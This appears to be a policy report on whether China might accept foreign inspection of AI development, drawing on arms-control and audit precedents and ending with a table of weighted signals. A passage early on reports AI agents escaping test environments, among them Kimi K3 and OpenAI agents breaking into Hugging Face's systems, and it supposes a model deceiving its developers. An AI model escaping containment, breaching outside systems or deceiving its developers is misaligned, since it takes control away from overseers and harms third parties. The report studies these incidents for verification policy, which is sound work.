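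The Soviet report on Chernobyl was not completely frank. It blamed the plant's operators and played down a flaw in the reactor's control rods, which international experts did not fully acknowledge until 1992. The accident's main international result was a treaty of September 1986 that obliges states to warn others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. That is level 2, which China has already accepted for AI on paper. The accident played only a limited part in the Stockholm agreement on inspections.

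China has its own record of accidents and cover-ups. In early 2003 officials hid the spread of SARS until an army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed them. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the official number of cases in the capital from 37 to 339. It later built a much better system for reporting diseases. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. High-speed rail was a national showpiece, as AI is now. Workers began burying one of the wrecked carriages within a day or so. After a public outcry, the government slowed its trains, reviewed new lines and published a report that held 54 officials responsible. Both episodes forced the government to tell its own citizens more, but foreigners were given no role in the Wenzhou investigation.

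An AI accident would also be easier to hide than a reactor fire. Radiation from Chernobyl reached Sweden, but a model that deceived its developers inside a Chinese laboratory might leave no trace abroad. Chinese systems, like American ones, can misbehave. In August 2026, AsiaOne reports, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of a closed test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Foreigners found out because anyone can download that model and test it. After an accident with an open model, foreign experts could likewise study the model at home, so they would have a weaker case for entering China.

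What an accident would do therefore depends on where it happened and who noticed.

| Accident | Beijing's most likely response | Effect on foreign access |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese system disrupts banks or power supplies in China | Dismissals, a Chinese inquiry and stricter licensing | Little |
| A Chinese laboratory briefly loses control of a model and nobody outside notices | Secrecy | None, or a tighter ban on talking to foreigners |
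| A Chinese system escapes and damages networks abroad | Denial at first, then a warning through the incident channel | Level 2 starts to work; declarations (level 3) become possible |
| An American system damages networks in China | Retaliation, or demands for guarantees about American laboratories | The best opening for visits on equal terms |

The last case is the most promising because it would make Beijing want inspectors of its own. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI tests its agents, and an American president would have had trouble refusing without offering some other proof. But Chinese officials might equally have treated the break-in as an attack.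 Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an emergency line.

Gorbachev had already promised inspections when the Chernobyl accident happened. It strengthened his position, and he used it against officials who were defending secrecy. If a serious AI accident happened in China while Xi still saw openness as the cause of the Soviet collapse, he would probably send in more Chinese inspectors rather than admit foreign ones.

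## How China has treated foreign inspectors before

Foreign inspectors have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times since 1997. China opened its chemical industry to them without a reformer like Gorbachev in power. Its leader was Jiang Zemin, a cautious man who took over the Party after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. The Soviet collapse in 1991 did not deter the Party from accepting these inspections. On other subjects, above all nuclear weapons, China has refused inspections for decades. This record is probably a better guide to AI inspections than the Soviet one, because many of the same Chinese ministries would handle them.

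### Chemical plants

The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. China's legislature approved the convention in December 1996, but the government completed ratification only on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, China also declared that it had once run a small offensive programme and said it had dismantled it.

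By the end of 2024, China had received 701 OPCW inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. According to the Chinese State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), this is more than any other member has received. That partly reflects the size of China's chemical industry.

Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts have to declare their plants. The OPCW picks some of them, gives two to five days' notice and sends a team for one to four days. The team compares the plant with its declaration and looks for signs that banned chemicals are made there. According to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, China's official report on implementing the convention, inspectors came 39 times in 2016. Eight visits were to plants handling chemicals close to weapons ingredients, and the team took and analysed samples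 on one of them. Seven were to plants handling widely traded chemicals with some weapons potential, and 13 to other chemical factories. The convention caps visits to those last two groups at a combined 20 a year per country, so China was at the limit.

The other 11 visits concerned weapons that Japan's army left behind in 1945. Beijing wants these inspections because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the weapons and the OPCW's findings put pressure on Tokyo. At the destruction sites, inspectors observe in person, use monitoring and recording equipment, and review documents (OPCW 2017).

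To prepare for chemical weapons inspections, China issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that an office in the industry ministry runs the system day to day, and that areas with large chemical industries have their own city and county offices. A plant manager in Jiangsu who expects foreign inspectors can therefore call a local official who has dealt with them before.

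Accepting inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention was a fairly small sacrifice for China. Chemical weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, and China would have lost trade by staying out, since members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members. The routine inspections have gone smoothly, but they haven't removed every suspicion. The US State Department says it cannot certify that China complies fully, because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could have military uses.

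Washington could demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no member has ever demanded one of another. China has its own reasons to dislike such inspections. In July 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck in and near the Gulf for weeks before Beijing agreed to a search by Saudi officials with American advisers. They found none of the chemicals, and Washington refused to apologise. Halsted worried that a challenge inspection that found nothing would leave the accuser more suspicious than before. The *Yinhe* search made China more suspicious, shortly before its diplomats began negotiating a nuclear test ban.

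### Nuclear material

China joined the IAEA in 1984 and later signed a safeguards agreement under which it lists civilian plants and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. Inspectors have worked at a Russian-supplied uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi and a small experimental reactor near Beijing. In March 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring into force an additional protocol, which expands the information a country gives the IAEA.

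China's additional protocol was a much smaller concession than it sounds. In countries without nuclear weapons, such protocols help the IAEA search for hidden nuclear work. China's protocol mostly requires it to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with those countries, so that the IAEA can check on them. Neither China's protocol nor any other nuclear power's opens its weapons programme to inspectors.

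China's record with the IAEA is a limited precedent for AI inspections. China has accepted international inspectors at nuclear sites, but it chose the sites and accepted no limit on its own weapons. It has also become less open where reporting is voluntary. The latest figure it has given the agency for its civilian plutonium stock is for the end of 2016.

### American auditors in Hong Kong and Shanghai

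The 2022 audit agreement, which involved American inspectors, is the best evidence from Xi's time in power. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 countries and territories, but China kept it out for almost 20 years. In 2009 Chinese regulators restricted access to audit papers on grounds of national security. A trial programme began in 2016 but soon stalled because the Americans thought they were seeing too little (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*, 2022).

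In 2020 Congress passed a law banning trade in a company's shares if the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, faced removal from American exchanges starting in 2024. American and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on inspections on 26 August 2022.

The Americans had made it a condition that they could choose the firms and audits themselves, see complete audit papers, and question anyone who had worked on an audit. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They deliberately included audits that China had earlier treated as too sensitive, among them audits of large state-owned companies. They also asked for documents on two set dates to see whether the Chinese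 authorities would deliver on time. PCAOB (2022) reported that nobody had withheld or blacked out anything.

Beijing described the same agreement as reciprocal. A Chinese official told CGTN (2022) that it rested on "equivalence", with each side able to inspect firms in the other's territory. The state magazine Beijing Review reported in *Cooperation and win-win results* that papers would pass through Chinese regulators and that companies would not have to hand over any that touched on national economic security. In practice the inspections run almost entirely one way, since hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China. But the wording let Beijing present a concession as a bargain between equals, and Washington did not insist on correcting it.

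Beijing also reduced what the Americans could inspect. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including the oil firms PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure ended the PCAOB's authority to inspect their future audits.

In its first reports, in May 2023, the PCAOB found serious failings in seven of the eight audits, and it later fined Chinese accounting firms. China did not end the agreement. American officials remained suspicious, and in February 2026 the head of the US securities regulator, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would look into whether China was gaming the deal (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, became the first head of the board to visit mainland China. He watched his inspectors at work in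 Shanghai (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026) and met China's securities regulator and a vice finance minister in Beijing. China had confined American inspectors to Hong Kong in 2022, but four years later they were working on the mainland, during a period of bitter disputes over chips and trade.

China gives much less access to Americans who come without a formal agreement. In July 2026 members of a US congressional commission that had called for tighter technology controls toured Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but failed to meet some of China's leading technology companies. The state news site China Economic Net headlined its item on the visit *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026).

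### The test ban and the vote on inspections

China had to negotiate over inspections near its weapons programme during talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty lets a member that suspects a secret nuclear test request an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. By 1996 these inspections were one of the hardest subjects in the talks, and the five nuclear powers met weekly to work on them and other subjects, the Acronym Institute reported at the time.

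Western governments wanted inspections under the test ban treaty to be easy to start. China wanted each one to need approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, and it did not want American intelligence to be used as evidence. The *Yinhe* affair gave China some reason for the second demand. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account sympathetic to Beijing, lists possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which the Chinese delegation held out to the end. In August 1996 the United States and China agreed on 30 votes, four fewer than China had wanted. Members may use evidence from national technical means, such as satellites, but not from espionage.

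China wanted to require more votes to send inspectors, which would have made inspections rarer but not ruled them out. Khrushchev, by contrast, had withdrawn his offer of a few inspections by July 1963 and would not accept even one. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

Signing had a military drawback for China, because a permanent ban would preserve the American lead in test data. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, the last that July, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000.

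Neither China nor the United States has ratified the nuclear test ban treaty. After the US Senate rejected it in 1999, the Chinese arms control official Sha Zukang said that Chinese ratification was "only a matter of time" and that American approval would make it easier (The Independent). The two countries completed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day. Together, these cases suggest that China accepts inspections when the United States does.

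Nobody can demand an inspection under the treaty because it is not in force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in June 2020. China denied it, and inspectors could not go to the test site to check.

China does cooperate with the monitoring network, which already operates. Six stations in China have passed international certification since December 2016, most recently one in Kunming in August 2025. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, reports that its head, Robert Floyd, visited several stations and the national data centre during a week in China. The stations monitor for explosions worldwide, so hosting them reveals little about China.

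### Wuhan, 2021

China at first accepted the World Health Organization's (WHO) work on the origins of Covid-19. In January 2021 an international team arrived in Wuhan, where doctors had first identified the disease. The team spent two weeks in quarantine and two weeks working with a Chinese team of the same size. It spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses.

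Members of the team had asked for raw data on 174 early patients and received summaries instead. Their joint report with the Chinese scientists, in March, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The day it came out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory theory needed more investigation. In July he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in the area. A Chinese vice health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan within a week, calling it disrespectful to common sense and arrogant towards science.

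The WHO could not insist, because its members have never given it the right to. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving it powers like those of weapons inspectors. China imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley the following month and restricted other Australian goods later that year. Beijing said the barley tariffs were a response to unfair pricing, but few people in Canberra believed that.

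This case is the closest parallel to an AI accident, and it is discouraging. The whole world had an interest in the answer, Beijing supported the WHO, and Tedros had praised China's early response. But the investigators were looking for blame, and they were examining only Chinese sites. An international team asking whether a Chinese laboratory had let an AI system escape would look much the same to Beijing.

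### Nuclear weapons

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons or let foreigners count them. It argues that the United States and Russia, with several thousand warheads each, must first make deep cuts. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. In July 2020 the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to China's level, though he knew it wouldn't.

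Beijing also has the military reason for secrecy that Khrushchev had, since an enemy can more easily destroy a small arsenal in one strike if it knows where the missiles are. That reason should weaken as China's arsenal grows, but Beijing has not yet become more open. In 2021 foreign researchers used commercial satellite images to find about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts, none of which Beijing had announced.

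Chinese and American officials held a rare round of arms control consultations in Washington in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. After the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, Beijing repeated that it would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage. Beijing may also suspend AI talks over Taiwan, so a verification agreement that depended on regular meetings would be fragile.

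### What the 2025 white paper offers

In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The government writes there that nuclear transparency should suit each country's circumstances and that states should practise it "voluntarily". The government considers openness about intentions more useful than openness about weapons, and does not say how many warheads it has. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) comments that detailed transparency "was never likely".

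In the same document, the government is surprisingly supportive of verification in other fields. It wants a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism". It also supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and says the largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals verifiably.

All three positions require little of China at present. The United States abandoned talks on a biological protocol in 2001, negotiations on nuclear weapons material have been stuck for decades, and the demand for verifiable cuts applies to Washington and Moscow. China is also the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not declared a halt to producing such material. Still, a Chinese diplomat who wanted to defend verification of AI could quote the white paper to colleagues, because it never describes verification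 itself as an American trick.

The section on AI covers only military uses. It calls for human control and for an international mechanism that every country can join, but does not mention verification. In discussing cyberspace, the government claims jurisdiction over all data and digital infrastructure on its territory, which would include data centres.

### Learning, image or a price

China once rejected arms control almost entirely, and in 1963 it called the limited test ban a fraud. By 1997 it had joined most of the main treaties, and its Foreign Ministry had a department for arms control. Scholars explain this change in three ways.

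Chinese officials may have learned from taking part in negotiations. As they did so, China trained physicists and diplomats who understood verification and came to think that agreements could make the country safer. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this explanation in a 1996 article and found little evidence of such learning. He thought most of the change was adaptation, in which China kept the same goals and the same distrust but used new methods.

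In *Social States* (2008), Johnston gives more weight to image. The test ban is his strongest case, because China accepted a real military disadvantage even though no one paid it to sign or threatened sanctions if it refused. He argues that Chinese leaders cared about being praised as a responsible power and feared the shame of standing almost alone against a popular treaty. The voting dispute fits this argument, since China bargained hard over inspections but was unwilling to wreck the treaty over them.

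In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros found that American pressure and incentives were a major reason China adopted controls on nuclear and missile exports, though Chinese officials gradually came to accept the rules too. In October 1997 China promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, and President Clinton then moved to implement a stalled agreement allowing American companies to sell China reactors. China signed the safeguards protocol at the end of 1998. In 2000 it promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and the United States waived sanctions and agreed to resume licensing the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets.

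These explanations cover different agreements and are compatible. For AI, concern for its image looks like a weaker motive for China than it was in 1996. China was then recovering from its isolation after Tiananmen, but in 2021 it refused laboratory audits even though most of the world wanted an answer about Covid. Material incentives worked both in the 1990s and in 2022. Learning is the slowest of the three, but the chemical inspections suggest that it can follow acceptance. Some Chinese officials distrusted foreign inspectors in 1997, and their successors have trained such inspectors in courses run jointly with the OPCW.

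### Four conditions

In these cases, it seems to matter whether the terms are equal, whether an international body does the inspecting, whether the rules limit which sites inspectors can enter, and whether China loses something by refusing.

| Case | Equal terms | International body | Limited sites | Cost of refusing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry, 1997 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lost trade, weaker claims on Japan | Accepted, more than 700 inspections |
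| Nuclear safeguards, 1989 and 2002 | Better than equal | Yes | Yes, from China's own list | Harder access to reactor technology | Accepted, narrow |
| Test ban, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Reputation | Signed, not ratified |
| Audits, 2022 | In wording only | No | Yes | Removal from American exchanges | Accepted, still running |
| Covid origins, 2021 | No | Yes | No | Reputation | First visit accepted, audits refused |
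| Nuclear arms talks | China says no | No | No | Very little | Refused |

Whether inspectors come from an international body has mattered less than Beijing's speeches suggest. China refused an international body in 2021 and accepted American inspectors in 2022. The clearest difference between the cases is that it tended to accept inspections when they were limited to certain sites and refusing would have had concrete consequences. Six cases are too few to prove this, and it is easy to find a pattern once the outcomes are known. But the two cases that fit the pattern least well, the test ban and the Wuhan visit, also had mixed results.

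### Applying the conditions to AI

Equal terms are harder to define for AI than for chemical weapons, which every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to give up. The United States has far more compute than China, so a common cap on training would bind American companies sooner, while a freeze at present levels would preserve their lead. China could insist, as it does on nuclear weapons, that the United States cut first. It might not, since it accepted a permanent American advantage under the nuclear test ban, though only after finishing its own tests. Equal access could also favour China, whose inspectors would see the more advanced laboratories, so the United States might be the first to refuse.

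Most of the sites would be commercial, as they are in the chemical industry. This helps because China has admitted foreign inspectors to hundreds of private and state-owned factories without treating each visit as a threat to the state. But a chemical inspector looks for a short list of known substances, and the manager can cover unrelated equipment. With AI, inspectors may need to examine the training run, which is often the company's most valuable asset. Counting chips at a declared data centre is much closer to a chemical inspection than checking training records is.

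No international body can carry out AI inspections yet. The OPCW recruits inspectors from many countries, and a host can reject individuals in advance. Most of the few people who understand the largest training runs work for the companies that would be inspected. An agency staffed from neutral countries would need years to build expertise. The audit deal shows that China can accept American inspectors directly if the text calls the arrangement mutual and the inspectors get documents through Chinese officials.

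Inspections of a limited set of sites would suit Beijing, but an agreement that covered only listed commercial data centres would miss hidden ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem by combining routine visits with a right to demand inspections of suspected sites. China signed the convention despite that right, which no country has used. Negotiators could copy this combination, perhaps adding a vote like the one in the test ban treaty to protect both countries from frivolous demands. The right would do little good, though, if either government's friends could block an inspection.

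For now, China loses nothing by refusing AI inspections, because nobody has asked for them. The 2020 US law on audits worked because it had a fixed deadline, applied automatically, and let China end the threat by complying. Washington's chip controls have none of these features, since presidents have loosened and tightened them for reasons unrelated to inspections. Congress could write a law tying chip licences to verification, but China could respond as it did in 2022, when it moved its most sensitive companies out of American reach before letting inspectors examine the rest. This time, that would mean running its most sensitive AI training on Huawei chips.

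To accept routine visits to declared commercial data centres, a Chinese leader would therefore have to do roughly what Jiang did in 1997 and Xi did in 2022, which takes a good bargain but not a leader like Gorbachev. Searches of undeclared sites, or of computers the army uses, would go beyond anything China has accepted before. To allow them, a leader would have to overrule the security services on a matter they regard as their own, as Gorbachev did.

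## Which signals would show movement, and how to weigh them

Gorbachev promised inspections in January 1986, and American inspectors reached Soviet missile bases 30 months later. In between, outsiders could have seen the change coming, for example when American seismologists set up instruments in Kazakhstan, or when the chief of the General Staff went to Stockholm to offer inspections. If Beijing decided to open its data centres to inspection, it would probably also have to take visible steps before the first inspector arrived.

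A step is strong evidence if a government with no intention of admitting inspectors would be unlikely to take it. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, called the step's "weight" here. For example, a step that Beijing would take in 60 out of 100 futures in which it accepts inspections within five years, and in 20 out of 100 in which it doesn't, has a weight of 60 divided by 20, or 3. A step that is equally likely in both cases has a weight of 1 and is not evidence either way.

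### Ten signals, strongest first

The weights below are guesses based on the precedents, so their order is more reliable than their size.

| Signal | Level of access | Where to look | Nearest precedent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal exemptions for foreign inspectors | 5 | Drafts and decisions of the legislature's standing committee | China's 1995 rules on controlled chemicals, two years before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 |
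| Security officials overruled in public | 5 or 6 | Who announces the policy, and articles in Party and army newspapers | Marshal Akhromeyev in Stockholm, 1986 | 8 |
| Pilot visit to one data centre | 5, at one site | Statements by the operator and the visiting team | The seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | 6 |
| Exchange of data on compute or models | 3 | Annexes to joint statements | Soviet missile totals in SALT II, 1979 | 4 |
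| Joint tests of unreleased models | 4 | Reports by Chinese and foreign testing laboratories | Soviet and American teams measuring each other's nuclear tests, 1988 | 3 |
| "Verification" in an official Chinese text on AI | 1, pointing to 4 or higher | Politburo study summaries, white papers, position papers | Gorbachev's statement of January 1986 | 3 |
| Beijing asks to inspect American sites | 1, pointing to 5 | Foreign Ministry briefings, state-media commentary accounts | China's insistence on "equivalence" in the 2022 audit deal | 2 |
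| A tested incident channel | 2 | Confirmation of a drill or an alert by both governments | The Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | 1.5 |
| A national register of chips and large training runs | 0, groundwork for 3 | China's AI law and the planning agency's standards | Local offices that track controlled chemicals | 1.5 |
| Technical agencies join the diplomats | 1 | Delegation lists | Scientists' talks on a nuclear test ban, 1958 | 1.5 |

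Legislation ranks first among the signals because inspectors could hardly work without it and a government would have little reason to write it for show. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress usually publishes drafts for comment, so outsiders could read the exemptions months in advance. The most revealing clause would protect the Chinese engineers whom inspectors interview, because a government planning a staged tour wouldn't need it.

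Outsiders are unlikely to see Xi overrule the Ministry of State Security, because Chinese leaders rarely argue in public. They might instead see a senior security official defend foreign inspections under his own name, as Akhromeyev did. The dismissal of an official would be weak evidence of a change in AI policy, because Xi has removed so many for corruption and disloyalty.

Pilot visits have a mixed record. Two years after the first seismic station opened in Kazakhstan, American inspectors were at Soviet missile bases. But China's 2016 trial audit inspections took six years to lead to an agreement, and the nuclear laboratories' 1998 demonstration led to none.

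Engineers are already building the equipment for an AI pilot. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is attaching taps to the network cables of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, so that a checker can re-run samples of the chips' work. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted similar instruments to H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes. Such equipment might one day check claims like "these chips are only answering users' questions, not training a model". A Chinese university that joined one of these projects, or let foreign engineers try to defeat its own version, would be running a small pilot.

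Beijing would find it hard to disclose data on its compute. An honest list of its chips would include smuggled ones, and Washington could use it to judge how well US export controls were working. A full declaration would therefore be a stronger signal than its place on the scale suggests. A partial one would mean much less. In SALT II the Soviet Union gave the United States official totals for its long-range missiles and bombers, but American inspectors did not arrive until nine years later.

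Joint tests are a stronger signal when they involve unreleased models. Anyone can download and test the leading Chinese open models, so a joint report on one of those would reveal little that foreigners couldn't find out alone. Chinese laboratories have the skills to take part in such tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

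To find official mentions of verification, a reader can search Chinese texts for 核查, the usual arms control term, and 视察, the term for inspection visits. A mention counts only if it applies the word to AI and to checks by outsiders, because the 2025 white paper already uses the word freely about other countries' nuclear weapons. Although this step began the Soviet reversal, it gets a weight of only 3 because Moscow had also accepted on-site inspection in principle in 1957, and nothing came of that for almost 30 years.

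### Weaker signals, and what would strengthen them

Beijing has come close to asking for access to American companies. On 30 August 2026, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian set conditions for AI talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Before any "substantive" discussion, it wanted Washington to prove that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also wanted independent audits of companies like Anthropic and mentioned joint testing of dangerous capabilities. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the United States has mostly met the condition about its own companies, partly because Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. If Beijing asked to include Chinese auditors in audits of American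 companies, it would find it hard to keep American auditors out of audits in China.

The incident channel will be some evidence of movement once both governments confirm that someone answered a call on it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, proposes more than a phone line, adding shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures and a joint review after each incident. Their model is the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea and in the air. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel that kept working through a crisis over Taiwan would therefore deserve a weight above 1.5.

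Delegation lists are the easiest evidence to get, but whom China sends also depends on Washington. In July Chinese officials were still asking what the talks would cover, partly to decide whom to send, Bloomberg reported. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that both governments pair senior officials with technical experts. If the Americans bring engineers and an agenda on testing, and the Chinese still send only diplomats, that would be worth noting. Even if China sent engineers, that would prove little by itself, since Soviet and Western scientists agreed in Geneva in the summer of 1958 that 160 to 170 control posts on land could help police a test ban, and the governments never built the network.

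Americans who take part in talks will learn more than the public will. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects no binding agreement for now but still values dialogue for this reason. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he writes that it often becomes clear during talks whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards.

### False signals

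General declarations are the most common false signal. Neither the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons nor the Shenzhen agreement on human control of AI included a way to verify compliance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out that the earlier official AI talks produced no joint statement, specific project or new rules. A declaration starts to matter when it contains something checkable, such as a number, a deadline or the name of the responsible agency.

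American descriptions of what Beijing has agreed to can also mislead. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported, based on a speech by Treasury Secretary Bessent, that the two countries would share methods of testing models in their new dialogue. As EconoTimes noted a week later, China's public summary did not list testing. The same promise in an official Chinese text would be a signal of movement.

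Beijing may also use safety talks mainly to complain about chip controls. Critics cited by ChinaFile expect this, and the Geneva talks of 2024 support their view. Sheehan wants Washington to walk away if Chinese officials care only about looser export controls, because a country that works on safety as a half-hearted concession won't do it well. He has a point about safety research, but inspections depend less on enthusiasm, since inspectors can see for themselves whether the chips are where the host says they are. China accepted audit inspections in 2022 only because refusal threatened its companies, and the inspections were still real. A Chinese offer that specifies what Washington could check in return for looser controls would therefore be a useful signal, while complaints about chips alone would reveal nothing new.

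Expert papers are easy to overrate. The November paper by Shih and colleagues shows that scholars in Beijing and Shanghai can work on verification openly. An American institute wrote the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), so it is not evidence about China. Expert proposals can also go unused for decades, as the 1962 proposal for sealed earthquake detectors did until 1986. An expert paper becomes a signal when its wording appears in a Chinese text written for officials.

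### Movement away

Some steps would lower the chance of a turn and deserve weights below 1. The clearest would be Beijing suspending the AI dialogue, as it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024. That might deserve a weight of 0.5. New secrecy rules covering data centres would also be a bad sign, as would the arrest of a Chinese researcher for sharing safety data with foreigners.

A slower kind of retreat is already under way. CISS, the Tsinghua University centre, says that American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba banned its staff from using the product. Each government is teaching its companies to treat the other country's AI as a security threat, and those companies will not welcome that country's inspectors.

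A step that looks like a retreat from inspections might be preparation for accepting them. China moved five large state-owned companies out of American auditors' reach just before it signed the 2022 audit agreement. If China moved its most sensitive training runs to military sites while officials were discussing access to commercial ones, an observer could reasonably read the move as retreat or preparation, and the state of the talks would be the better guide.

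### Silence when nobody has asked

Beijing's position is hard to read mainly because Washington has never publicly offered reciprocal AI inspections. Moscow had turned down inspection proposals for decades, so its change in 1986 was easy to see. Beijing's silence would be just as likely if its leaders were privately willing as if they had ruled inspections out, so it has a weight close to 1 and is almost no evidence either way.

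Even China's apparent rejections are hard to interpret. Chinese officials attacked Dario Amodei's September essay, but it had criticised China as well as proposing a slowdown. When American AI executives and employees made similar appeals in June and July without the same focus on China, Chinese officials did not respond. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that the Party will always answer an attack on itself before it considers the accompanying proposal. They found scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technical and policy experts. Some influential experts expressed interest in slowing development as one response to the risks, but Sheehan and Zhuang add that no part of the wider community is embracing a slowdown.

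Washington has sometimes said less in public than Beijing. The Asia Society noted that after the May summit, only Beijing formally announced the AI dialogue. An observer who watched only China could blame Beijing for a delay that Washington had caused.

The lack of an offer also lowers the estimate itself, because a turn requires somebody to propose reciprocal inspections and Beijing to accept them. To use invented figures, if there is a 25 per cent chance that Washington makes a serious offer within five years and a 20 per cent chance that Beijing accepts it, the chance of a turn is 5 per cent, leaving aside the possibility that Beijing proposes inspections first. If an American president made the offer tomorrow, the estimate would rise to 20 per cent before any Chinese official had responded. If Beijing then refused, that would be strong evidence against a turn, unlike its silence today.

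The offer would not have to be sincere. The Soviet officers who drafted the January 1986 plan expected Washington to refuse it. Time reported that some American hardliners had supported strict inspection demands because they thought Moscow would refuse them. Both governments then found it awkward to go back on what they had proposed.

### Would Washington admit Chinese inspectors?

In 1987 Washington wanted the right to inspect Soviet factories and missile sites at 24 hours' notice. As Soviet agreement became more likely, the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies objected. A Pentagon official told Time that the thought of Soviet inspectors walking around an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". In August American negotiators reduced their demand to a few sites. The Reagan administration said that a worldwide ban needed less checking because no factories or launch sites would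 remain in use. Conservatives such as Senator Orrin Hatch complained that the new terms were too weak.

The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, and Soviet inspectors stayed at the gate of a Utah factory for 13 years without roaming the plant. Chinese inspectors could similarly stay out of an American data centre's server rooms and measure only its power supply and the cables that connect it to the outside world. They would learn far less than if they walked among the servers, so American agencies might tolerate it.

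American law shows how much inspection Washington has been willing to accept. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. A 1998 law let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress attached the same exceptions to an AI agreement, Beijing would copy them, and either government could keep inspectors away from the sites that mattered most.

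The Trump administration has not said publicly whether it would admit Chinese inspectors, but its related statements suggest reluctance. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead in AI. On 8 September he ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Before that month's talks, according to the Center for American Progress, American officials had suggested that AI laboratories in both countries should "police themselves". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, also said that the companies could regulate themselves, according to Qi. Officials who don't want their own government to inspect American laboratories are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors there.

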